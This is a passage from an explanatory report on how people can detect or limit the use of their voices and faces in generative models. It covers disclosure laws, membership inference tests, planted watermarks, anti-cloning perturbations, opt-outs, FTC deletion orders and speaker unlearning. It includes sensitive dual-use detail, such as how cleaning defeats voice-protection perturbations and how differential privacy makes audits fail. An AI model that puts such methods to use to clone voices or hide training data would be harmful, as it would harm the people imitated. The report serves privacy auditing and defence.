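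Two laws now require some disclosure. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, makes developers of generative AI post a summary of their training data. The EU's AI Act requires a similar summary from providers of general-purpose models, who have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. A model that only turns text into speech may fall outside the EU rule.

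| Question | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the data come from? | Sources or owners of the datasets | Large public datasets by name, and the most heavily scraped web domains |
| How much is there? | Approximate number of data points | Size of each type of data, in broad bands |
| Does it include personal information? | Yes or no | No direct question |
| Does it include synthetic data? | Yes or no | A description |
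| How many people are in it? | Not required | Not required |
| Did they agree? | Not required | Not required |

A developer could answer "no" to California's question about personal information even if its corpus contained faces and voices, because the law uses the state's privacy definition, which leaves out much public material. The EU's list of domains might show that a developer scraped a podcast host, but it wouldn't name Halima's show. The list would almost certainly omit the small website of Ruth's photographer.

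The published statement about *Alania-2*, the Turkish cloning system, shows roughly what a reader can learn in practice. It appeared in November 2026 as a section of a research paper, not as a filing under either law. It says that the real speech came from YouTube videos in YODAS with Creative Commons terms, and that the built-in voices are invented and belong to nobody. If Halima has never put a Creative Commons label on a video, her own uploads are probably not in the real speech, though someone else may have uploaded a copy. She can't learn how many speakers there are, whether any of them agreed to have their voices used to train a cloning model, or whose recordings were used to train the larger model behind the synthetic speech.

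A disclosure about licensed data can leave the same gap. Stable Audio 3, a music and sound generator, has a statement that its medium and large models were trained on licensed AudioSparx material and Creative Commons recordings from the website Freesound. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) points out that this doesn't show that the developer cleared every right. The statement also doesn't show whether anyone whose voice is in a Freesound recording agreed.

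## Test whether a model was trained on a given person

When a company keeps its training data secret, outsiders can't see the best evidence of whose recordings are in it. Disclosure laws don't require the company to name anyone, and a defendant can argue, as Apple's lawyers did in the Chicago suits, that the claimants have shown only that their recordings were online. Outsiders can examine the model instead. If training on a recording changes how the model handles that recording later, a claimant may be able to detect the change.

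Researchers call this membership inference. The tester gives the model an item, computes a score from the response, and concludes that the developer used the item if the score passes a threshold. The method relies on a common side effect of training, which is that models usually make smaller errors on items they learned from than on similar items they didn't. (Whom a cloned clip imitates is a separate question.)

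A tester can ask about one file, one person or a whole collection, and each requires different material and access.

| Subject of the test | What the tester must have | What the tester needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| One file | That exact file and, for voice cloners, its transcript | Its output, and often the probabilities behind the output or a copy of the base model |
| One person | A few clips or photos and, for one kind of face test, the person's name | Its output |
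| A collection | Dozens to hundreds of files, and as many similar files that the developer certainly didn't use | In published tests, its error or its probabilities on each file |

*SLMIA-SR* (2023) defines the person-level test for speaker recognition software and explains that the tester's clips don't have to be the ones the developer used. Halima could therefore test a model with an episode she recorded last week.

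### One recording

In *AudioTrace*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tried to detect whether a single recording had been used to train an audio language model, which gives text answers to questions about a recording. These models don't clone voices, but their developers also train them on podcasts and online videos. Developers typically pair each recording with questions and answers that its owner never sees, so the owner has to run the test without them.

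The researchers collected 1,285 recordings from YouTube videos published after 1 January 2026. They drew 640 at random and had an AI model write a transcript, a caption and about seven questions with answers for each. They used this material to fine-tune three other models, Qwen2.5-Omni, SALMONN-2 and Step-Audio-2-mini, whose earlier training data predated the videos. They kept the remaining 645 recordings out of the fine-tuning. Before the fine-tuning, standard scores could not separate the two groups of recordings in the two models for which the researchers report this check.

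Their method, AudioTrace, then tests a recording in four steps:

1. The model under test receives the recording and generates 30 questions about it. Standard requests for a transcript and a caption bring the total to 32.
2. The same model answers all 32.
3. Software reads the probabilities behind each word of the answers and computes how uncertain the model was.
4. The software averages the two most uncertain answers into one score. Low uncertainty counts as a sign that the developer used the recording.

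The researchers report the results as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen recording used in training gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unused one. A result of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Older methods, adapted from tests for text and video, scored between 0.49 and 0.52. A list of 30 questions, the same for every recording, reached 0.55 at best. AudioTrace reached 0.56, 0.59 and 0.60 on the three models.

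The models had retained much more than AudioTrace could detect. When the researchers used the actual training questions and answers instead of questions the model generated, the AUROC rose to about 0.82 on the two models they tested this way. Generated questions only roughly match the ones the developer used, and AudioTrace worked better when the match was closer. It also worked better after more training, with the AUROC on SALMONN-2 rising from 0.56 after one pass over the recordings to 0.63 after five.

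Many commercial services don't reveal probabilities. To handle this, the researchers drew eight answers to each question and measured how much the answers agreed. This gave an AUROC of 0.54 on the one model they tried.

### What an AUROC of 0.60 is worth

A claimant needs a test that rarely accuses an innocent developer. That is much harder to achieve than an AUROC of 0.60, which may be misread as being right 60 percent of the time.

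Suppose the scores of used and unused recordings form two bell curves of equal width, with the used curve slightly higher. Let d be the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of a bell curve's width). Then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For an AUROC of 0.60, d is about 0.36, so the curves overlap almost completely. A threshold that wrongly flags 1 percent of unused recordings sits 2.33 standard deviations above the centre of the unused curve. That is 2.33 − 0.36 = 1.97 above the centre of the used curve, and only about 2.5 percent of a bell curve lies that far out.

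Given 1,000 recordings used in training and 1,000 that weren't, the test would flag about 25 of the used recordings and 10 of the unused ones. It would miss the other 975 used recordings.

The bell curves are an assumption, but they fit the published figures fairly well. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5 percent of recordings not used in training, they predict that the test catches about 10 percent of those that were. AudioTrace's combined score caught 10.4 percent on the model where it did best, 9.9 percent on SALMONN-2 and 5.7 percent on Qwen2.5-Omni.

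The chance that a flagged person was in the corpus also depends on the other evidence. If Halima had a 10 percent chance based on that evidence, a flag at the 1 percent threshold raises it to about 22 percent. If the test doesn't flag her episode, the chance hardly changes. Sun and colleagues describe the scores as "statistical evidence rather than definitive proof".

### One speaker

A different test, for voice cloning models, works much better, at least under favourable conditions. In *Hearing the Whispers*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models, CosyVoice2, F5-TTS and XTTS-v2, on recordings from two research collections of English speech, leaving some speakers out for comparison. To test a person, they gave the model a clip of that person and had it speak the same words in that voice. They then used a speaker encoder to measure how close the result was to the original.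 Clones of speakers in the fine-tuning data tended to be closer than clones of those left out.

AUROC ranged from 0.84 to almost 1.0 across the models and collections. It rose with the number of clips, from about 0.87 with one clip to nearly 1.0 with seven to nine. With seven to nine clips, the test correctly identified about 95 percent of the speakers whose data was used in training and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others. The tester needed only the model's output.

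Cai and colleagues also tested single recordings and got an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.90. The test still worked when the recordings not used in training came from speakers whose other recordings were in the training data. The tester needs the exact recording and its transcript, and must know which public model the company started from, to fine-tune a copy and learn what recordings used in training look like. The test is more accurate on recordings with few pauses, so those are the better choice for an audit. The AUROC was 0.94 for recordings with less than a fifth silence and 0.75 for those with more than 60 percent.

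These results apply when a company fine-tunes a model on a fairly small group of speakers. In one of the two collections, the fine-tuning set had 5,000 clips from fewer than 50 people, an average of more than 100 clips each. A voice actor who suspects that a company built a product from a few hours of studio recordings is in a similar position.

Halima's position is very different if her podcast supplied one of hundreds of thousands of voices in a general corpus. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, including a person's recordings in a large corpus made that person's clone only slightly more similar to their real voice. Such a small difference would be hard to detect for one speaker, because similarity also varies from clip to clip.

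Developers can also make the test fail. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned one model with differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one training item can affect the model, and the test's AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.54. Few companies may want to use differential privacy because it usually lowers speech quality, but it is another reason not to treat a negative result as proof that a voice wasn't used.

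### One face

The best-known face test is for models built on CLIP, the OpenAI design that LAION used to match pictures with captions. In *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (2022), Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues show such a model up to 30 photos of a person and have it choose among 1,000 names for each photo. They repeat this with 21 phrasings, such as "a photo of" followed by the name. If the model picks the right name for most of the photos in at least one phrasing, they conclude that its training data included named photos of that person.

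On models trained with LAION-400M, the test correctly identified more than 69 percent of 144 actors who each appeared fewer than 300 times among the 400 million image-caption pairs. It produced no false positives, but the researchers had found only eight people who weren't in the captions, so the true false positive rate could still be as high as 31 percent (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05).

In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers trained their own models on a smaller dataset after adding photos of 100 actors and leaving out another 100. With 75 photos per person, the test identified more than 95 percent of the people in the data and wrongly flagged less than 1.8 percent of the rest. With ten photos it identified about two in three, and with a single photo about one in four.

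They argue that such tests can prove unauthorised use. But a lucky match from 1,000 names is likelier than one in a thousand, because a model can probably narrow down the names from a person's apparent age, sex and ethnicity. A correct pick is therefore weaker evidence than those odds suggest. The test also depends on captions that contain names, so it would miss Ruth, whose caption doesn't name her.

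For image generators, *Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a different test, in which the tester covers part of a face and examines how the model reconstructs it.

### A whole collection

Weak evidence from single files can add up if the claimant has many files. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four open models. AudioGen and TANGO generate sounds from text descriptions, AudioLDM2 generates sounds, music and speech, and FIGARO composes music as notes instead of audio.

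The researchers first tried to detect single files with several existing methods, then applied dataset inference, which tests a collection as a whole. It compares the average score of the suspected files with the average of an equal number of files that the developer certainly didn't use. Welch's t-test then gives a p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least this large if the suspected files were no different from the unused ones. They counted a p-value of 0.01 or less as a detection.

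| Model | Training data | Best AUROC for one file | Files needed for an average p-value of 0.01 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGen | About 4,000 hours | 0.55 | 900 |
| FIGARO | 176,000 music files | 0.52 | 300 |
| AudioLDM2 | 29,500 hours | 0.55 | 300 |
| TANGO | 46,000 clips | 0.71 | 20 |

TANGO was the easiest to test, probably because it had the smallest training set and so retained more about each clip.

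The bell curves explain why collections help. The gap between two averages stays at d however many files the tester adds, while the random error in that gap shrinks. With n files on each side, the gap measured against its random error is

z = d × √(n / 2)

and a p-value of 0.01 requires z to be about 2.33. At an AUROC of 0.60, where d is 0.36, that takes about 85 files on each side. At 0.55 it takes about 340, which is close to what Proboszcz and colleagues found for AudioLDM2. With exactly that many files the test would succeed only about half the time, so a careful claimant would bring at least twice as many.

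Most clips in these tests last about ten seconds, so 900 of them total two and a half hours. The researchers think media companies could supply the required number of clips but most individual artists could not. Halima could cut 14,400 such clips from 40 hours of her podcast, but clips of one person in one studio resemble each other, so they would provide much less independent evidence than 14,400 unrelated files. A t-test that ignored this would make the result look far more certain than it is.

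### Why the false positive rate is hard to establish

A judge can't learn from any of these experiments how often the test would wrongly accuse one particular company. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that outsiders can't measure this false positive rate. Here, it is the chance that the test would flag Halima's episodes if the developer had trained the same model without them. Measuring it would mean training the model many times without her episodes and counting how often the test still flagged them. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the corpus or the exact training procedure, and could hardly afford to repeat the training anyway.

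Claimants therefore need a substitute for the missing model, usually a set of files that the developer can't have used. Zhang and colleagues find problems with each common choice:

- **Later files.** Halima could compare her old episodes with ones she published after the model came out. But she may have bought a new microphone or moved on to other topics since then, and the model could respond differently for those reasons.
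- **Files from just before and just after the cutoff date.** These are more alike, but they can only support a claim about a narrow period. The developer may also have collected its podcasts long before the official date, in which case none of the tested episodes would be in the corpus even if her older ones were.
- **Unpublished files.** She could compare her episodes with takes she never released. Publishing has side effects, though. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model whose developer had removed every Harry Potter book would still find the name "Harry Potter" more familiar than an alternative the author had rejected, because so many other pages mention it.

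The last problem is less serious for a voice than for a text. If the corpus contains a fan's copy of an episode, it contains Halima's voice, so her claim that the developer used her voice is correct even if the developer took nothing from her own feed.

People who sound like Halima are a bigger worry. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that such tests often flag unused items that closely resemble used ones. If the corpus contains a podcast by Halima's sister, the test might flag Halima even if none of her own recordings were used. Rezaei and Liu imagine an auditor presenting a test result in court, and the developer responding by showing how badly the test performs on similar items.

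AudioTrace avoids most of these problems because Sun and colleagues decided at random which recordings to use. A claimant can't do that for a model someone else has already trained. Good results in a controlled experiment are a reason to take a test seriously, but they don't establish its false positive rate on a model whose training nobody outside the company observed.

### Plant a marker before publishing

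A claimant can supply the randomness in advance. Suppose Halima's software can hide any one of 1,000 inaudible patterns in a recording. Before she publishes anything, she draws a pattern at random, adds it to every episode and leaves a sealed note of its number with a lawyer. When a suspicious model appears, she measures how strongly its output matches each of the 1,000 patterns, and ranks them. If the developer never used her episodes, the model can't have learned which pattern she drew, so hers is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. As Zhang and colleagues prove, this gives

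false positive rate ≤ k / N

where N is the number of patterns and k is the lowest place that counts as a match. With 1,000 patterns and a place in the top ten, the rate is at most 1 percent. She doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the corpus.

The pattern has to survive training, which is possible in principle. *Hidden Echoes Survive Training in Audio To Audio Generative Instrument Models* (2024) reports that models reproduced faint echo patterns hidden in their training audio. *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models* (Epple, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) found that marks in training music, some of them inaudible, noticeably changed a music generator's output.

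The most relevant test for voices is in *LambdaMark* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which hid a 32-bit code in 2,500 speech clips, fine-tuned three audio generators on the clips, and looked for the code in new audio from each one. The detector found it in 69 to 100 percent of the new clips, depending on the model and the kind of fine-tuning. It raised no false alarms on output from models that hadn't learned from marked clips. For one voice cloner, YourTTS, as few as 100 marked clips were enough for the detector to find the code in 99 percent of the output.

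The mark survived less well in Spark-TTS, which, like many recent voice models, converts speech into a limited set of tokens. Even with a stronger mark, the detector recovered only 74 percent of the code's digits, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That is still informative, because if Halima drew her code at random, an unrelated clip would match at least 24 of its 32 digits only about once in 290 tries.

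A more serious obstacle is that one person's marked clips may be too small a share of a large training set to detect. In these experiments, the marked clips made up the whole fine-tuning set. Zhang and colleagues cite research on text in which a mark was detectable when it covered 5 percent of the training data, but Halima's 40 hours would be about 0.04 percent of a corpus the size of Emilia. A marker is more promising for a company with a large archive, or for an actor who fears that someone will fine-tune a model on a particular set of recordings. It does not help with recordings that scrapers have already collected.

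Zhang and colleagues also accept one kind of proof that needs no marker, which is making the model reproduce a long stretch of the original. A chance match is very unlikely if the passage is long and the tester didn't supply it. A convincing voice clone made from a reference sample doesn't qualify, because the sample supplied the voice. If a model produced two minutes of one of Halima's episodes, with the same words, pauses and door slam, that would be much stronger evidence that it was trained on the episode.

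### Ask the developer for comparison files or records

Proboszcz and colleagues want developers to publish which files they trained on and to keep a set of similar files out of training. If a developer chose the excluded files at random, auditors would have the fair comparison group that claimants lack. To test whether a model was trained on a given person, the developer would have to leave out every file of some people, since leaving out only some of Halima's clips would still let the model learn her voice.

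This requires trusting the developer's records, and a developer with records that good could look her up directly. Files held out of training are more useful for measuring how much can be learned about a model's training data in general from the model, or for checking a list that somebody doubts.

In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to hand over records such as lists of downloaded files, the addresses they came from and the logs of training runs. If a list includes the address of Halima's feed, she no longer needs a statistical test. But the records may be incomplete, and a claimant in a US court often has to survive a motion to dismiss before seeing any of them. A membership test could be most useful at that stage, because the claim only has to be plausible. The Chicago plaintiffs don't cite such a test among their reasons for thinking ElevenLabs used their recordings, and a well-designed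 one might have strengthened their argument.

### What each result can support

| Result | In a complaint | In an audit report |
|---|---|---|
| A test like AudioTrace flags one recording | A minor supporting fact beside other evidence | "Weakly consistent with use", with the share of used and unused files that the test flags |
| The same test doesn't flag it | Nothing for either side | "Inconclusive", not "unused" |
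| A speaker test on a fine-tuned voice model flags a person, using several clips | A good reason to request the records behind that voice | "Probable use", if the test passed similar speakers who were certainly not in the data |
| CLIP repeatedly picks a person's name | Support for a claim that the data included named photos | The number of photos, names and comparison people |
| A collection differs from unused files at p ≤ 0.01 | Support for a claim by the collection's owner, which the developer can attack through the choice of comparison files | The p-value, and how the auditor chose the comparison files |
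| A planted marker ranks in the top 1 percent | Strong evidence of use | A false positive rate of at most 1 percent, with proof of when and how the owner drew the marker |
| The recording is in the developer's own training records | Direct evidence of use | The file, the version of the dataset and the model trained on it |

An audit report should also state how many tests the auditor ran, including the ones that found nothing. If an auditor runs a test with a 1 percent false positive rate on 20 models, there is an 18 percent chance of at least one false positive, even if none of the developers used the recordings.

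## Keep a person out of a model, or take them out

People who want to keep their face or voice out of a model can act before they publish a recording, before a developer trains on it, or after training. Some options stop training on the recording, some stop imitation from a reference sample, and some do both.

| When | Option | Effect on training | Effect on imitation from a reference sample |
|---|---|---|---|
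| Before publication | Protective perturbation | Spoils fine-tuning on the protected files, for some models | Spoils a clone made from a protected file, for some models |
| Before training | Opt-out registers, robots.txt, removal requests | Keeps files out of later collections whose makers comply | None |
| After training | Deleting the model | Ends the use of what that model learned | Ends it for that model, if no copies exist |
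| After training | Unlearning | None, since the model has already used the recordings | Can block it, in the altered model |
| During use | Steering | None | Weakens it, where the operator runs the steering |

### Change the recording before publishing it

Protective perturbation means making small changes to a recording or photo before it goes online. People should barely notice the changes, but a model that learns or copies from the file should produce a poor result.

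AntiFake, an early tool for protecting voices, picks a second speaker who sounds very different from the person it protects. It then alters the person's recording until an encoder gives it an embedding close to the second speaker's. Listeners still recognise the person, but a cloning model that relies on the embedding produces a different voice.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSpeech*, wanted to protect against fine-tuning as well, and to ruin the quality of the clone along with the likeness. Their tool works in a loop:

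1. The software adds small random changes to the recording, within a fixed limit.
2. A stand-in voice model re-creates the recording from the altered audio and the transcript.
3. The software computes a score from the result.
4. It adjusts the changes to lower the score, then repeats from step 2.

The score has three parts:

score = (gap between the model's output and the altered recording) + 10 × (distance of the output from pure noise) + 0.05 × (audible change to the recording)

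Training shrinks the gap in the first part, so if the gap is already small, a model learns little from the file. The second part pushes the model towards producing noise, and the third keeps the recording pleasant enough to publish.

In one test, the researchers fine-tuned the voice model BERT-VITS2 on a single speaker's audiobook recordings. They count a similarity above 0.25 as a successful clone.

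| Recordings used for fine-tuning | Similarity of the clone | Words that recognition software got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.604 | 24% |
| With random noise | 0.472 | 28% |
| Protected by AntiFake | 0.254 | 49% |
| Protected by SafeSpeech, ignoring audible change | 0.204 | 99.6% |
| Protected by SafeSpeech, full score | 0.223 | 85% |

Zhang and colleagues write that methods like AntiFake can't withstand fine-tuning, but AntiFake reduced similarity almost as much as SafeSpeech did. SafeSpeech's main advantage was making the clones unintelligible. It did less well on a second collection with 18 speakers, where two of the five models still passed the 0.25 threshold.

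The protection lowers sound quality. Eighty listeners rated the naturalness of SafeSpeech's protected recordings at 3.19 out of 5, which a podcaster might not accept. Making the changes quieter weakens the protection. Halving the limit on the changes raised the similarity between the cloned and real voices from 0.204 to 0.302.

#### What an independent test found

In *RVCBench*, Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested SafeSpeech and two other tools, Enkidu and POP, on 22 freely available voice models. They cloned speakers from protected reference samples, with plain random noise as a comparison. For two model families, they tested an older and a newer version. The last four columns show how similar the clone is to the speaker, so lower numbers mean better protection.

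| Protection | Naturalness of the protected recording (software's estimate, out of 5) | FishSpeech | Fish Audio S2 (newer) | Higgs Audio | Higgs TTS 3 (newer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.39 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| POP | 3.00 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Enkidu | 1.52 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| SafeSpeech | 1.48 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

Every protection was weaker against the newer version of FishSpeech. This may be partly because newer models clone better from any recording, but that wouldn't explain why POP stopped the older version completely and hardly hindered the newer one.

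On most models, random noise scored within 0.06 of SafeSpeech, though the noise was slightly louder. Much of SafeSpeech's effect on zero-shot cloning may therefore come from simply making the recording worse, which random noise also does. The software's estimate of 1.48 for naturalness is also far below the 3.19 that SafeSpeech's own listeners gave. People and software rate differently, but neither number suggests the change is inaudible.

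#### What happens when someone cleans the file

Someone who wants a clone can also try to clean the protected recording first. When Zhang and colleagues tested this, cleaning raised the fine-tuned clone's similarity score from 0.204 to 0.284 and cut the share of wrong words from 99.6 to 57 percent. The higher score is above their own threshold for a successful clone, although they call the protection robust.

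Jin and colleagues were more optimistic because they found that clones made from cleaned samples were usually still worse than clones made from unprotected ones. In *De-AntiFake* (2025), Fan, Chen and colleagues found that existing cleaning methods neutralise much of this protection, and that a method designed for the purpose neutralises more.

Newer tools are designed to fix these weaknesses. *Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026) sets fixed limits on how audible the changes can be and reports running up to 45 times faster than earlier methods. *SceneGuard* (2025) instead adds audible background noise that suits the scene, on the theory that software can't easily separate it from the speech.

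Any tool of this kind has a deeper problem, because Halima chooses her protection once, on the day she publishes. Anyone who saves the file can wait for a better model or cleaning method, and she can't update their copy. Researchers made this argument in 2021 about Fawkes, a University of Chicago tool that alters photos so that face recognition software learns the wrong features for a person. They showed that newer recognition models could undo its protection of photos collected earlier. Fawkes is also designed to counter face recognition, so it shouldn't be relied on against image generators or nudification.

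Perturbation does not protect recordings that are already public, and a fraudster needs only a few seconds of unprotected speech. Halima could protect every new episode and still have hundreds of unprotected old ones online. Dennis would need his daughter to run the software before she posted the birthday video.

### Ask scrapers and dataset makers to leave it out

Perturbation at least works without anyone's cooperation. The next options depend on other people reading a request and obeying it.

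Hugging Face, which distributes CommonPool's table of links, works with a tool from Spawning that lets people search the dataset for their own material and remove it. Hong and colleagues don't consider this meaningful consent, because people have to know the dataset exists and then find themselves in it. Ruth would have trouble with both, since she has no reason to look and her photo's caption doesn't name her.

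LAION-5B's makers also offered a search tool and suggested that people use it to start a removal request. The tool could also help someone gather information about another person, and its website is no longer accessible. When one person found their medical records in the dataset, a LAION author replied that the website hosting them was responsible, because LAION's makers "are not hosting any of these images". LAION later removed the links to children's photos that Human Rights Watch reported.

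A website can also publish a file called robots.txt, which tells crawlers which parts of the site they may copy. Its limits are easiest to see in the order of events:

- Common Crawl, the archive behind CommonPool, follows robots.txt. But CommonPool uses its snapshots from 2014 to 2022, and many sites only began to restrict AI scraping in 2023.
- The software that downloads CommonPool's pictures doesn't check each site's current robots.txt, for practical reasons, according to one of its developers.
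- The software does respect instructions attached to individual images. A site owner who has blocked AI scraping across the whole site may see no reason to label each picture too.

Hong and colleagues add that robots.txt isn't legally enforceable, and that AI crawlers have recently faced accusations of ignoring it. (EU copyright law gives some force to machine-readable opt-outs, but the right belongs to the copyright holder, so Ruth's photographer could use it and Ruth couldn't.)

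All these methods leave the work to the person with the least information. Ruth doesn't control the photographer's robots.txt, and Halima may not control her podcast host's. Even a successful removal request changes only the next version of the dataset. People had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller subsets 2.2 million times by the time of the audit, and derived datasets may still contain a file long after it is removed from the original.

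If a dataset consists of links, it is usually most effective to ask the website hosting a picture to remove it, because later downloads of the dataset will then not include it. YODAS v3 distributes the audio itself, so Halima would have to ask its makers directly.

None of this prevents imitation. Dennis was never in a corpus, so he has nothing to opt out of.

### Have the model deleted

A regulator can order a developer to delete both the recordings and the model trained on them. The US Federal Trade Commission did this in a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever.

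In 2017 Everalbum added a feature to its app that used face recognition to group photos. According to the FTC, the company told users it wouldn't apply face recognition unless they turned it on, but it activated the feature for everyone outside three US states and the EU, and those users couldn't turn it off. It also promised to delete the photos and videos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them.

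The settlement, which the commissioners approved unanimously in 2021, required Everalbum to delete the photos and videos from deactivated accounts and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' uploads. World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* reports that Everalbum also had to delete the face embeddings it had computed from users' photos. Washington Legal Foundation (2021) thought the settlement was probably the FTC's first to cover models as well as data.

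The order covers any model developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information, so Everalbum couldn't keep a model by arguing that Ever users' photos were a small share of its training data. Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception" and noted that the FTC had previously let companies that broke data protection law keep their algorithms.

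#### OkCupid's photos at Clarifai

In 2014 the founder of Clarifai, a face recognition company, asked the dating site OkCupid for user data. OkCupid, whose founders had invested in Clarifai, handed over nearly three million photos, along with location and other information, and set no formal limits on their use. OkCupid's privacy policy didn't allow this, and the site neither told users nor let them opt out, according to the FTC's complaint.

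The FTC began investigating after a 2019 New York Times article and settled with OkCupid and its affiliate Match in March 2026. The settlement permanently bars both companies from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. Its published terms don't require anyone to delete anything, and the FTC didn't accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. The FTC didn't fine the companies, because it has no power to do so for this kind of violation.

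Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the OkCupid photos. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on them and had never shared the data with third parties. It didn't tell Reuters how many models there were or how long it had used them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that nobody outside the company knows whether other models derived from the deleted ones survive.

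OkCupid's users had to wait more than eleven years, and the only evidence that the models are gone is the company's word. Everalbum's deletion was at least required by an order the FTC could enforce.

Deleting a model removes what it learned from everybody, so unlike with the other remedies, nobody has to prove how much one person's photos contributed. That is presumably why the Chicago plaintiffs ask for models to be destroyed or retrained. Deleting a voice-cloning model also stops people from using it to imitate anyone, though a fraudster can switch to another model.

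### Make a finished model forget a speaker

Few courts would destroy a large model over one person's recordings, so researchers have looked for ways to change a model instead. The simplest form of unlearning is to delete the person's data and train the model again without it. Kim and colleagues tested this with ten speakers and found that it barely changed how well a zero-shot model copied them, because such a model can copy a voice from a short clip even if it never trained on that voice. Training the finished model further on everyone else's recordings did little more, lowering the similarity of the ten speakers' clones to their real voices from 0.708 to 0.675.

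More aggressive methods damaged the model. Reversing the training signal for the ten speakers cut the similarity score of their clones to 0.402, but the score for clones of other people also fell, from 0.649 to 0.437. Pushing the model's output for the ten away from its original output cut their score to 0.179, but speech recognition software then got 47 percent of the words wrong, because the model had learned to produce something close to noise rather than a different voice.

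#### Teacher-Guided Unlearning, step by step

If Halima asked a company to make its model forget her voice, the company could use Kim and colleagues' method, Teacher-Guided Unlearning, which would train the model to respond to a sample of her voice with a random voice.

1. The company copies its finished model. One copy, the teacher, stays as it is. The other, the student, will change.
2. The teacher receives the transcript of one of Halima's recordings but no voice sample. It still starts from random noise, so it speaks the words in a different voice each time.
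3. The student receives the same transcript and part of Halima's real recording. Its training target is the teacher's version, in the random voice.
4. In between, the student trains in the usual way on recordings of other people, so that it doesn't lose the ability to clone them.

The teacher is needed because the target has to match the transcript frame by frame, and no recording exists of a random stranger saying Halima's words with the same timing.

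The loss for step 3 is the gap-filling objective that Voicebox uses for all its training, with the teacher's speech in place of the real recording:

forget loss = average of | m ⊙ (ū − v(x̄ₜ, c, z, t)) |²

As in Voicebox's own loss, v is the model's prediction, z stands for the speech sounds of the transcript, t sets the mix of noise and speech, and m limits the loss to the gap. The other parts are:

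- x̄ is the spectrogram of the teacher's speech, and x̄ₜ is its mixture with the random noise x₀.
- ū = x̄ − x₀ is the direction from the noise to the teacher's speech.
- c is the audible part of Halima's recording.

The full loss also includes the ordinary loss on other speakers:

total loss = 0.2 × ordinary loss + 0.8 × forget loss

Suppose one entry in Halima's real recording is 0.8, the noise is −0.4, and the same entry in the teacher's random voice is 0.1. In ordinary training, the target would be 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Now the target is 0.1 − (−0.4) = 0.5, so a student that still copies Halima adds (1.2 − 0.5)² = 0.49 to the forget loss. Since the random voice changes every time, the student does best by ignoring the information about her voice in her sample.

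#### How well it worked

| Model | Similarity, ten forgotten speakers | Similarity, other speakers | Wrong words, forgotten / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% / 2.1% |
| Retrained without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% / 2.3% |
| Teacher-Guided Unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% / 2.5% |

For comparison, real recordings of two different people scored 0.09 on average, and a quarter of such pairs scored above 0.17. After unlearning, a forgotten speaker's clone therefore resembles that speaker about as much as a somewhat similar stranger does. Twenty-five listeners rated the likeness 4.44 out of 5 before unlearning and 1.28 afterwards.

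Listeners found the speech produced for the forgotten speakers slightly worse than the original model's, by 0.45 on a scale where 3 means much worse. They heard almost no difference for other speakers. Similarity scores for people who happened to sound like a forgotten speaker also fell only slightly, from 0.637 to 0.622.

The method can also protect people whose voices are not in the training data. In a separate test with one such speaker, similarity fell from 0.678 to 0.186. Dennis could in principle use it, but he would have to give recordings of his voice to a company that had none. Each of the ten speakers in the main test contributed about 15 minutes of audio. The company would also have to repeat the training as new requests came in. The main test took 145,000 further training steps, compared with 500,000 to train the original model.

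#### The spk-ZRF score

A low similarity could hide a weakness. If the model always replaced Halima's voice with the same substitute, such as her own voice at a higher pitch, someone could work backwards to the original. Kim and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the speaker-Zero Retrain Forgetting score, or spk-ZRF, which is meant to show how random the replacement voices are:

1. The unlearned model speaks a sentence using the forgotten person's sample.
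2. The original model speaks the same sentence with no sample, and so in a random voice.
3. A speaker encoder computes an embedding of each, and a standard formula called softmax turns each embedding into a list of positive numbers, P and Q, that add up to 1.
4. The tester measures how far apart P and Q are, repeats this for many sentences and subtracts the average from 1.

The measure in step 4 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With M as the midpoint of the two lists, (P + Q) / 2:

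JSD = ½ Σ P log(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q / M)

spk-ZRF = 1 − average JSD

If the lists have only two entries each, P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.5), then M is (0.7, 0.3), the divergence is about 0.10 and the score is about 0.90. Identical lists would score 1.

For the ten forgotten speakers, the spk-ZRF score rose only from 0.846 to 0.871, while similarity fell from 0.708 to 0.169. For other speakers, spk-ZRF stayed at 0.857. The score is therefore a poor way to tell whether a model still copies someone. It also compares each output with a single random voice, so a model that gave every forgotten person the same average-sounding voice might score well, even though the score is meant to detect that kind of fixed pattern. A checker should ask for similarity scores first and listen to several outputs for the same person.

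### Steer the model while it is speaking

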